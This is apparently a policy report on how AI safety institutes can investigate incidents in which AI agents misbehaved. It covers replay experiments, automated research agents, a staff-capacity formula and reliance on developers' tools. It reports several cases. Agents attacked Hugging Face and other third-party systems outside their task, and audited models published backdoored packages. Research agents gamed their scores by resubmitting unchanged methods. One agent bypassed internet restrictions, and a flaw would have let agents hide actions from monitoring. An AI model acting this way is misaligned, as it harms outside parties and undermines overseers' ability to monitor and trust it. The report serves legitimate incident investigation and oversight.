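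The number of replays an institute needs depends on the size of the effect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 69 to 23 percent, it needs about 15 replays of each version. For the same chance of detecting a fall from 45 to 35 percent, it needs about 370 of each. A first experiment can therefore show within hours that a remedy works well, but a nonsignificant result from a small experiment does not rule out a modest effect.

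Asking the model takes fewer resources, but the answers depend heavily on the question. In 75 percent of replays, Opus 4.7 answered that it had authorisation. When Anthropic then asked who had granted it, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model answered every time that it did not. A better check is to show pieces of the evidence separately to fresh copies of the model. Copies of Mythos 5 attributed 79 percent of the system outputs from its run to real systems, while the model had clearly done so for only 1 percent during the incident. The model could recognise the evidence, but something about the long run changed how it interpreted that evidence.

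All of these rates come from Anthropic's study of its own models. Anthropic relied heavily on models to grade the results and could not check every grade by hand. It is more confident in comparisons between versions of an experiment than in any single rate, because a grader that is slightly too strict will usually be too strict for both versions.

### Rebuilding the scenario

A replay starts with a transcript in which an agent has often already done something wrong, so the model may continue the pattern. This is a particular problem when investigators test a different model, which has to continue from actions it never took. For instance, when Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 into the Mythos 5 transcript, Opus 5 declined to go ahead in every replay, but it went ahead almost every time in the internal research model's transcript. An institute that had tried only one of these transcripts would have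 badly misjudged the model.

Investigators can avoid this by rebuilding the scenario and starting each model from the beginning. Anthropic did so with an internal version of Petri. The auditor model simulated a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Anthropic then counted the runs in which the model did something severely harmful, such as publishing a package with a hidden backdoor or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 took such actions in 82 percent of 150 runs. The rates for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were 31 and 33 percent.

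These figures do not measure the chance of an attack in ordinary use, because the auditor tries to draw out bad behaviour and nobody knows how often real users give models impossible tasks with unclear limits. Realism was also a problem, since in every harmful run the model had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. The gap between Mythos 5 and the newer models is more informative than any of the three rates, although Anthropic warns that the details of the auditor can affect even how the models rank.

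Rebuilding an incident can also test an explanation of it. Anthropic made a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, and none of the eight production models it tested attacked the simulated site. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its scoring, a habit known as reward hacking, attacked the site in 38 percent of runs. This supports the idea that reward hacking can lead to attacks of this kind, but it does not show that reward hacking caused the attack by OpenAI's agents, which were different models with different training.

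Only a developer can search much further for causes. Anthropic had removed some training exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish a task, partly because users might find the model lazy. It later trained another version of Mythos 5 from a point midway through training, with more of these exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10 for biased reasoning, where 1 is best, this version averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. Anthropic now considers the removal a mistake, though it has not found a single root cause. An institute could request such an experiment but could not run it without the developer's training data and partly trained model.

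AISI can test other models without that help. In September 2026, two months after the alert about its own incident, AISI published an evaluation of unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, in which an agent tampers with software that others will install. In simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out these attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### What agents can do when a score tells them they are right

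Research agents do best when a program can quickly check whether an attempt has worked. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents this kind of feedback. This is a developer's own study, because two of the three researchers were at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme and the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

The agents had to reduce ten known failures in small open-weight models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the result.

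For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improved from 60 to 80 out of 100 would have closed half the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which favours methods that improve results on every benchmark. A method that closed 80 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 20 percent on another would score 40 percent, and one that left any benchmark unimproved would score zero. The evaluators also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

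For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On the seven failures the researchers covered, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. But the humans had only one attempt, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150, so some of the agents' lead may be luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat the human results as a direct comparison.

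Six hours would be fast enough in a crisis, but the agents began with three to five validated benchmarks for each failure. For a new kind of incident, an institute might have a handful of transcripts and no benchmark. A single hastily written test would not be enough, because agents that optimised against just one benchmark did not find a fix that generalised. Chen and colleagues list as future research a tool that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. An institute would need such a tool to use agents this way on the first day of an incident.

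The fixes were also partial. In trials on sycophancy, the complete system closed 23 to 29 percent of the gap. If a developer announced a similar fix after an incident, it would be accurate to say that the fix reduces the problem but doesn't solve it.

A monitor and a second review found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. If an institute asked an agent to test a developer's fix, the agent could likewise repeat the test and report only the batch of runs in which the fix looked good. The institute can guard against this by setting the number of runs in advance and keeping all the results. Possible deliberate sabotage of such research by a model is a separate problem.

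### What happens without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions whose answers a program could not check. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The first paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The second was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike the data it was built for. AISI staff co-authored the study, and two of them helped set up the first question and review the agent's answer.

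Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 in API credits, graphics processors and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission. They gave one of Claude's papers 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix one bug in the agents' software, but the agents resolved every other technical obstacle themselves. Nine of the eleven study collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. One agent checked a result that seemed to reverse its conclusion and found a mistake in the statistics.

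The agents went wrong in the conclusions they drew from their experiments. They began with sensible hypotheses, similar to those of the original researchers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and abandoned the hypotheses too soon. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning the research. They went through about fifteen rounds of revision this way, and their own reviewer never accepted a draft. Both runs ended with more than half of the API credit unspent.

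The same habits would do damage in an incident. An agent investigating the Opus 4.7 attack might have started with the domain record, found that it barely changed the model's behaviour, and stopped there. It could then have reported that evidence in the transcript made no difference, and missed the banner that cut access to the company's systems by two-thirds. Or an agent might replay a repaired model ten times, see no attack and declare the fix a success, when it would take roughly 300 runs without an attack to show a rate below 1 percent.

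Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A further run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced similar failures, so the problem is probably not specific to one model or set of tools. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better. For now, their results are a good reason not to leave an agent to answer an open question such as "why did this happen?" on its own.

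### Which experiments could an institute delegate?

Most follow-up experiments combine work that someone can check quickly with work that depends on judgement. An institute can give AI agents much of the work that is quick to check, but it first has to separate that work from the rest.

| Experiment | What someone can check quickly | What depends on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying the agent with changed evidence | Whether the edit is in place, and how often the model took a specified action | Where to start, which explanations to test, and what the difference means |
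| Rebuilding the scenario | Whether the software runs and the tools give the right outputs | Whether the scenario is realistic enough, and which details of the incident mattered |
| Testing other models in it | Whether every model had the same task, tools and budget | Whether the comparison is fair, and what the rates imply for ordinary use |
| Testing a developer's fix | How often the behaviour occurs before and after, over a fixed number of runs | Which variants to include, and how low a rate is acceptable |
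| Finding the cause in training | Whether a retrained model scores better on a set test | Which part of the training to change, and whether the test captures the real failure |

Two of AISI's projects involve tasks that fall mostly in the middle column. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI's engineers used frontier models in July 2026 to look for configuration faults in the institute's research platform. Finding such faults would be useful in an incident, since all four of Anthropic's incidents began with a misconfigured environment. An engineer can check a reported fault by looking up the setting. A report of no faults is much harder to check, because there is no particular setting to look up.

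The other project, from October, tested whether coding agents could re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. AISI wanted to know how much managed access protects such tools, since restricting who may use a tool achieves less if an agent can rebuild it from a paper. An institute that has a description of a developer's scaffolding but not the code could likewise ask an agent to rebuild it. The institute could then run inputs from the incident logs through the rebuilt version and compare the outputs with the recorded ones. If they differ, the rebuilt version is not yet good enough for experiments.

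Even for tasks like these, somebody has to define success in advance. Hans and Bilionis (2026) point out in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* that a prompt alone does not reliably make an agent track its progress or check that its evidence supports a paper's claims. Their workflow therefore turns each selected claim into a target that the agent has to meet. According to The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software*, a field report by OpenAI and academic partners found that when agents modernised old research software, much of the work shifted from writing code to verifying results. OpenAI sells such agents, so it had little reason to exaggerate how much verification they require.

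The work in the judgement column carries a more serious risk than failed experiments. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that when research is hard to supervise, its results may look convincing and still contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. The paper is about research on making future models safe, but a mistaken explanation of an incident could go unnoticed in the same way. The minister could then approve the wrong remedy even though the replays ran correctly and the charts were accurate.

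An institute can reduce this risk by having staff write the plan before any agent starts work. For the Opus 4.7 attack, staff might list three rival explanations: the model thought the company was fictional, thought it had permission, or would have attacked regardless. Evidence that the company was real should stop the model under the first explanation, a prohibition should stop it under the second, and neither should stop it under the third. Agents could then build and run the replays overnight, while staff decided how many transcripts to read by hand and which results would make them abandon an explanation.

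## How much does human checking limit the gain?

Letting agents work overnight saves staff time only if checking the results takes less time than doing the work by hand. Checking a search is fairly quick because the scanner cites the messages it flagged. But staff may have to go back through much of the evidence to check an agent's explanation of why another agent attacked a company. An institute estimating how much more work it could handle has to count the hours spent checking.

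### A formula for capacity

The gain is the amount of work that the same staff can finish with the tools, compared with what they could finish without them:

gain = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s + c)

Here f is the share of the original work, measured in staff hours, that the tools can do, and s is the speed-up on that share. If s is 20, a job that used to take 20 hours takes one hour of staff time to set up and run. The checking that the tools create is c, also as a share of the original work. Without c, the formula is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it.

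Suppose the tools can do 80 percent of the work 20 times faster, and checking takes 15 percent as long as the original work. For every 100 hours of original work, staff still spend 20 hours on what the tools cannot do, 4 on running the tools and 15 on checking. The total is 39 hours, so staff can do about 2.6 times as much work in the same time. Without any checking, the gain would be 4.2 times. With infinitely fast tools and the same checking, it would be only 2.9 times.

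These inputs are illustrative, and the real values vary widely between tasks. In the example search of 40,000 transcripts, most flags were false alarms, but reviewing the flags took about 1 percent as long as reading the whole archive. Checking a claim about motive could take much longer. If the other inputs stay the same, the tools stop saving time once checking takes 76 percent as long as the original work.

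It is also easy to get f wrong. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours in meetings and four hours coding with an agent at four times the usual speed. Without the agent, the coding would have taken 16 hours and the whole day's work 20 hours instead of eight, so the gain is 2.5. The correct f is 16 out of 20, or 0.8. Setting f to 0.5 because the researcher used the agent for half the day would give a gain of only 1.6.

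### The backlog from a tenfold workload

If the whole investigation consisted of 1,200 transcripts and 20 specialists could share the work evenly, they would need 30 working days without tools, compared with three for the 122 transcripts from AISI's cyber range.

| Tools | Hours needed per 100 original hours | Gain | Working days to finish | Work left after three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1.0 | 30 | 90% |
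| As in the example | 39 | 2.6 | 11.7 | 74% |
| Infinitely fast | 35 | 2.9 | 10.5 | 71% |
| Half the checking | 31.5 | 3.2 | 9.5 | 68% |
| Able to do 90% of the work | 29.5 | 3.4 | 8.9 | 66% |
| No checking | 24 | 4.2 | 7.2 | 58% |

The tools save more than 18 working days, but the institute would still have about three-quarters of the work left when the minister expected an answer. Halving the checking would save almost twice as much time as making the tools infinitely fast.

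To finish in three days, the institute would need a gain of ten, which means spending no more than 10 staff hours on work that would otherwise take 100. That is impossible while the tools cannot speed up 20 of those 100 hours. If the tools could do 95 percent of the work 40 times faster, staff would have about two and a half of the 10 hours left for checking.

A sustained surge is worse than a single large case. If ten weeks' worth of normal work arrived every week, the backlog at an institute with a gain of 2.6 would grow by 7.4 weeks' worth of normal work each week.

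### What happened when programmers wrote more code

Software companies already have this problem, because developers with AI tools write code faster than their colleagues can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it goes into the main version.

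By April 2026, the average developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The company's total had risen to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers had grown only by a factor of 1.5. Automated reviewers took on much of the extra work. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21 percent.

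These figures suggest that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose only about 1.7 times, not much more than the number of reviewers did. The company produced three times as much partly because people examined a smaller share of it closely. An institute under pressure might do the same by approving summaries that nobody had compared with the transcripts. Its gain would then look closer to 4.2 than to 2.6, but some of the errors would reach the minister.

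The company saw no obvious fall in quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, although He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects. Changes written with AI took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to approval than similar changes by the same developers.

Developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI, and doubled only after about nine months. With stricter controls for other changes at the company, He and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. They consider even this closer to an upper bound than an average, because the company did not limit spending on the tools and had many new projects. An institute that first tries such tools during an incident can probably expect a gain closer to 12 percent.

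*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Those who adopted the full range of AI tools made 180 percent more commits, the small saved changes that make up a project, but worked on 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases. A release can contain more changes than before, so the gap between 180 and 30 percent may exaggerate how much of the gain is lost before release. But the paper also found that the number of new apps rose in four app marketplaces while total use did not.

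The elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort is an estimated 0.25. It measures how easily more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and a value below 1 means that each is of limited use without the other. In a simple version of the model behind this estimate, with equal weights on AI output and human effort, doubling AI output while human effort stays the same raises final output by 21 percent. Unlimited AI output raises it by only 26 percent. An institute can gain more by moving the people who no longer have to read every transcript into checking, as the capacity formula assumes.

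### How large is the speed-up?

Studies disagree widely on how much time AI saves. In early 2025, METR found that experienced developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR repeated the experiment in late 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). Developers from the original study took 18 percent less time with AI and new recruits took 4 percent less, but both results were compatible with no improvement.

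METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The study therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time.

METR's analysis of 5,305 transcripts from seven of its staff in January 2026 gave much higher figures. A model estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and these estimates were 1.5 to 13 times the time that staff actually spent. The person with the highest figure usually ran more than two agents at once. METR treats these numbers as a soft upper bound on the real gain, partly because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

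Self-reported gains fall in between. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times faster with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, ranging from 1.4 to 2 times across questions. Even these estimates may be too high, since developers in the early-2025 experiment overestimated the time they saved by 40 percentage points. METR's employees, who know about that result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

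If f is 0.8 and c is 0.15, speed-ups of 1.5 and 13 would give an institute gains of about 1.1 and 2.4. These gains may be somewhat low, because the time METR measured probably includes some checking. A speed-up of 20 is optimistic for an agent that a person supervises closely, but it may be too low for a scanner that reads thousands of transcripts unattended.

AISI has also run an experiment on office work, which is closer to the reporting side of an investigation. In its February 2026 pilot study, *AI and the future of work*, 500 people attempted workplace tasks with or without a model released in early 2025. Those with the model scored 25 percent higher but did not finish significantly faster overall. An institute might likewise get a better report from its tools without getting it sooner.

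The results varied by task. People with the model took 42 percent less time to interpret information for others, which is much of the work of briefing a minister. They did no better at organising and prioritising work, although graders agreed least on how to score that task. The participants were members of the public, and AISI calls the results preliminary, so they are only a rough guide to what specialists could do with newer models.

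### How closely does this resemble incident analysis?

Incident analysis resembles programming. Agent transcripts consist largely of commands and code, and in both kinds of work an expert has to understand material that a model produced. But Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply outside software, and incident analysis differs from programming in ways that could make the gain larger or smaller.

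In some ways, checking is harder for an institute than for a software developer. A developer can run a program to see whether it works and undo the change if it doesn't. An institute has no equivalent test for a claim about why an AI agent attacked a hospital, and a minister cannot easily take back a public statement.

Other differences favour the institute. A company must maintain all the code it accepts, whereas investigators can ignore most of what a scanner reads. An institute also has a fixed set of questions to answer, so it does not need its tools to produce as much as possible.

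A ratio of staff hours also leaves out some of the benefit. When nobody would have done the work by hand, as in the Hugging Face investigation, the hours saved mean little, and the benefit depends on whether the resulting account is reliable enough to act on.

### Elapsed time and other limits

A minister cares more about when the answer arrives than about how many staff hours it took. If the developer takes five working days to hand over its records, the tenfold investigation would take 35 working days without tools and 16.7 with them. The answer would arrive only 2.1 times as fast, even though the staff are 2.6 times as productive. However, agents can work through nights and weekends, so a scan that starts on Friday evening could be ready on Monday.

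The gain also depends on how many specialists are qualified to check the tools' work. In the example, the tools reduce 600 specialist-days to 234, of which 90 are for checking. If only five of the 20 specialists have the security clearance and experience to check, the checking alone will take 18 working days, longer than the 11.7 that the formula gives for the whole investigation. Clearing and training more checkers in advance may therefore shorten an investigation more than buying faster tools.

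In normal times, money is a smaller problem. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on one coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. At the higher rate, the tool would cost about $1 million a year for 100 technical staff.

An investigation can cost far more. The three Hugging Face investigators used about $400,000 in credits over six days, or roughly $22,000 per person per day. If 20 specialists spent at that rate for 12 working days, they would use about $5.3 million, more than half of CAISI's reported annual budget. The actual cost would depend more on the volume of records than on the number of staff. A larger budget also would not remove a supplier's limits on processing speed.

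Officials also have limited time. The analysis agents in the Hugging Face investigation wrote more than a thousand pages, which would take over 33 hours to read at two minutes a page, while a minister may have half an hour. Staff have to decide which few findings matter and how certain those findings are, then explain them to several departments. If officials can absorb only one substantial briefing a day, producing five will not speed up decisions.

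### Will better models keep up?

If Greenblatt is right that incidents are outpacing the models that help explain them, an institute's tools will fall further behind each year. He thinks the attack on Hugging Face was easier to understand than future incidents may be, partly because the agents reasoned in ordinary language and were not generally much more capable than people. In his view, later models may do most of their reasoning in internal activity that nobody can read directly. He also expects larger incidents, perhaps involving teams of agents that run entire companies.

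The capacity formula partly supports his view. With f at 0.8 and c at 0.15, the gain cannot exceed 2.9, however much speed increases, while the number and length of transcripts can keep growing. Better models can keep up with that growth only if they also take over more of the work or need less checking.

The available figures on pace weakly support this. AISI reports that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. If it doubles three times a year, it grows eightfold. In METR's survey, the median respondent estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, an increase of about half. But a task eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as hard to understand, and neither figure measures incident analysis directly.

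There is a reasonable case against Greenblatt. A more accurate scanner raises fewer false alarms, and a model that explains its evidence clearly is quicker to check. Demirer and colleagues note that human review could hold back software less if models wrote better code or took over more of the later stages. Some developers already want to remove human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute between people who see human review as the main obstacle to higher productivity and people who think humans must stay accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM has instructed its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

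An institute could hardly go that far when a minister will act on its findings. But it may not need to, because checking does not have to grow in proportion to the number of records. If 1,200 agents worked separately and mostly made the same few mistakes, the checking and the work that tools cannot do might grow only threefold while the number of transcripts grew tenfold. In the example, this would reduce the total from 234 specialist-days to 87, which 20 specialists could finish in less than four and a half days.

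When agents work together, the amount there is to understand may instead grow faster than the number of transcripts. Going from 122 agents to 1,200 raises the number of possible pairs from about 7,400 to about 719,000, a nearly 100-fold increase. Most pairs never interact, but investigators have to find out which ones did. Greenblatt's claim is therefore more convincing for incidents like the attack on Hugging Face than for a large number of separate failures.

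An institute could test the claim by giving each new generation of models the records of the same past incident and timing how long staff take to find and correct the errors in the model's account. That would show how quickly the tools are improving. To find out whether incidents are also getting harder, the institute would have to give one model the records of an older and a newer incident and compare how long staff take to check each account.

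## What if the tools belong to the company under investigation?

The estimates so far of how much work an institute could handle assume that it can use its tools whenever it needs them. But the most capable models run on their developers' servers, so the best tool for reading the evidence may belong to the company whose agents did the damage. In the Hugging Face investigation, staff from METR and Redwood used OpenAI's models, on OpenAI's premises, to study an attack by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI was generous with the tools, and its control over the evidence, the questions and the published text probably limited the findings more than its control over the tools did. The investigators could not have avoided those limits by bringing their own model.

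### What a supplier controls

A developer that supplies the analysis tools controls at least seven things. Wijk and colleagues describe how most of them worked at OpenAI.

| The supplier controls | What this could do to an investigation | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Limit which models investigators can run | They could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model in the attack |
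| Price | Make repeated scans too expensive | OpenAI gave them free credits |
| Rate limits | Slow down every scan | OpenAI raised the limit tenfold in two steps, at their request |
| Refusals | Block any request that contains attack code | Cyber classifiers, filters for requests that look like hacking, hindered the work until OpenAI lifted them |
| Model version | Change the tool halfway through | OpenAI supplied special versions of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards |
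| Query logs | Reveal what the investigators suspect | The analysis agents ran on OpenAI's own models, so OpenAI could have logged their queries |
| Continued service | Interrupt or end the work | The investigators returned twice, each time at OpenAI's invitation |

Investigators would soon notice a refusal or a low rate limit, but they might miss a change of model. If a developer updates its model during an investigation, the recall the institute measured for its scanner may no longer hold. An institute could detect this by running the scanner on the same labelled transcripts every day and comparing the results.

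The query logs could give a developer an advantage, because they show which agents the investigators are examining and which explanations they are testing. There is no evidence that OpenAI used the logs this way. It had little need to, since the investigators sent it six versions of their report before publication. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report until it was published.

Reliance on free credits is the easiest of these problems to fix. METR does not take payment from developers for such assessments, but its policy allows it to accept credits. An institute with AISI's budget could buy its own credits. It would still depend on the developer for higher rate limits and for a model without the usual filters.

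### The questions OpenAI allowed

On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six were about which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. That question was fair, since the impossible tasks did drive agents to look for ways to cheat, but it also moves some of the attention from the model to the test.

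The agreement left out three questions that METR had recently proposed for such inquiries: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and how it could be fixed. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and OpenAI's planned remedies.

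Under the terms, an institute could therefore have told a minister what happened and which model did it, but could have said little about whether it could happen again, who was affected or whether the fix works.

OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July. It chose 26 June because a model had then gained administrator access to Artifactory, the internal software store that hosted the message board, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. The dates suit a study of that attack, but OpenAI has said elsewhere that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July. The investigators examined about one week of events that lasted at least seven weeks.

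The cut-off also weakened the findings about that week. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over machines running Artifactory, so they could probably have edited or deleted old messages on the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think such changes are unlikely to have materially affected their data, but they could not rule it out because they had no transcripts from those last days.

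### The missing model and the redacted text

About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI calls HPIM, short for "highly-persistent internal model". The investigators could read its transcripts but could not query it, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either.

This may have been a sensible safety measure, but it ruled out the most useful follow-up experiments. Nobody could replay HPIM from the moment it joined the attack to see whether a clear prohibition would have stopped it. When a model is involved in an incident, an institute should therefore ask the developer to keep it in a sealed environment where investigators can still run it.

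OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, and the investigators had to paraphrase others. OpenAI also withheld some details of how it had trained and used HPIM, which could matter a great deal in explaining the agents' behaviour.

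A government institute should ask for at least the safeguard the investigators had. A statement at the top of their report says that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions without an agreed description of what was missing. OpenAI could still delete facts, but the investigators could tell readers if they thought this left the report incomplete.

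The investigators also could not check some evidence after they left the building. They lost track of which agent had written one of the passages they quote, and they could not confirm whether an agent had gone through with an experiment that would ruin its chances at its task. An institute could avoid such gaps by keeping its access to the records until it publishes.

Besides the contractual pressure, the investigators write that METR's work depends on good relationships with developers, and that they knew a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. These concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, although the investigators stand by their conclusions. They also made some changes in response to OpenAI's comments on the report's emphasis and tone.

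AISI would face the same pressure. A company could respond to a harsh incident report by ending AISI's early access to its new models, and most of AISI's ordinary work depends on such access. AISI also advises ministers who may want good relations with the same companies.

### What cooperation made possible

Despite these limits, the investigators quickly got a great deal from OpenAI. They reached an agreement and started work on its premises that evening. The transcripts included the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI attested that nothing in them was redacted. Its researchers also made time for questions during a busy period.

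OpenAI also supplied more data when the investigators asked for it. On 3 August the investigators proposed a much broader set of records but offered to continue without it. OpenAI chose to continue without it because assembling the records would take substantial extra time. But on 12 August it offered the larger set of transcripts in which the investigators later discovered the tampering.

The report was unflattering to OpenAI, describing hundreds of agents attacking another company, often after recognising that this was outside their task. METR and Redwood have continued to publish unwelcome findings. In October they reported new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had patched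 all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

An investigator that depends on the company's tools can still publish serious criticism. The bigger danger is that it never gets to examine some questions, and a minister reading its report may not notice what is missing. An institute that accepts limits on what it can examine should list the excluded questions on the first page of its briefing.

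### Can the service stop in a crisis?

A developer may have good reasons to switch off its agents just when investigators need them. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reported. Inference means running a trained model, so an analysis agent that searches transcripts is doing inference with tool use.

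Ordinary customers seem to have kept their service during OpenAI's 11-day pause. The company resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference" on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also paused some inference in its research clusters, for runs in which a model could execute code.

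An institute using a public model through the normal service would probably not have noticed either pause. A team with special access to an unreleased model inside OpenAI might have lost that access for 11 days, nearly twice as long as the Hugging Face investigators spent on site. The team also could not have planned around the September pause, because OpenAI set no end date. The pause would last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and carried out more security testing.

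Customers did lose access to Claude Fable 5. SuanNi's *From Claude Fable 5 Shutdown to GLM‑5.2 Full Release* reports that Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 and withdrew both within three days after the US government demanded it. Goniomma's *GLM-5.2 passes the frontier vibe check* (2026), citing WIRED, links the withdrawal to American concerns about alleged Chinese ties at SK Telecom, a Korean company with access to Mythos. Both accounts are second-hand. Fable was available again by mid-July, when Hugging Face tried to use it, so the interruption lasted about a month at most.

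A month would be far too long in a crisis. Anthropic also did not control the decision, so a promise from the company to continue service would not have helped. AISI is particularly exposed because the leading developers are American, and the US government could restrict their exports for reasons unrelated to Britain.

A government can also cut off its own agencies' access to a tool. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to drop its limits on military use. The State Department moved its internal chatbot from Claude to an OpenAI model, and the Treasury announced that it would stop using Claude. A federal judge blocked the order in March. Agencies could replace Claude for everyday office work, but replacing a scanner during an investigation would be harder because staff would have to validate the new model first.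 CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so a similar order would apply to it.

### What the law adds

AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States work with developers under voluntary agreements. A developer can decline to join an investigation, set conditions, as OpenAI did, or withdraw. Neither institute has a general legal power to demand a model or its logs, although a court or another authority, such as the police, may be able to obtain records in a particular case.

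The European Union has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026, when the Commission could begin enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Through its AI Office, the Commission can demand documents, appoint outside experts and require access to a model, including its source code, for an evaluation. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

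These powers would have helped only partly in the Hugging Face case. The Act generally does not cover research and testing before a developer puts a model on the market. OpenAI described HPIM as a research model that was not intended for production, so it could have argued that the Act did not apply to the model behind about 95 percent of the agents. The powers would have been easier to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available.

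The Act also gives the Commission access to a model to evaluate it, which is different from a right to use the model, with high rate limits and no filters, to read several billion tokens of evidence. Formal demands also take time, especially if the developer contests them. In a crisis, the Commission would probably get more in the first week by asking informally, though a developer may be more willing to agree when it knows that a fine could follow.

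### How Hugging Face did its own analysis

Hugging Face, the victim, investigated the same attack without OpenAI's tools and at first without knowing that OpenAI was involved. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an AI model helped to detect the intrusion by sorting through the company's security alerts. Hugging Face then had to use a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the attacker had done.

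It first sent the log to leading models through their developers' commercial services. The services blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands, and their filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The blocked requests were to Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The security newsletter tl;dr sec points out that there is no mention of anyone trying OpenAI's models.

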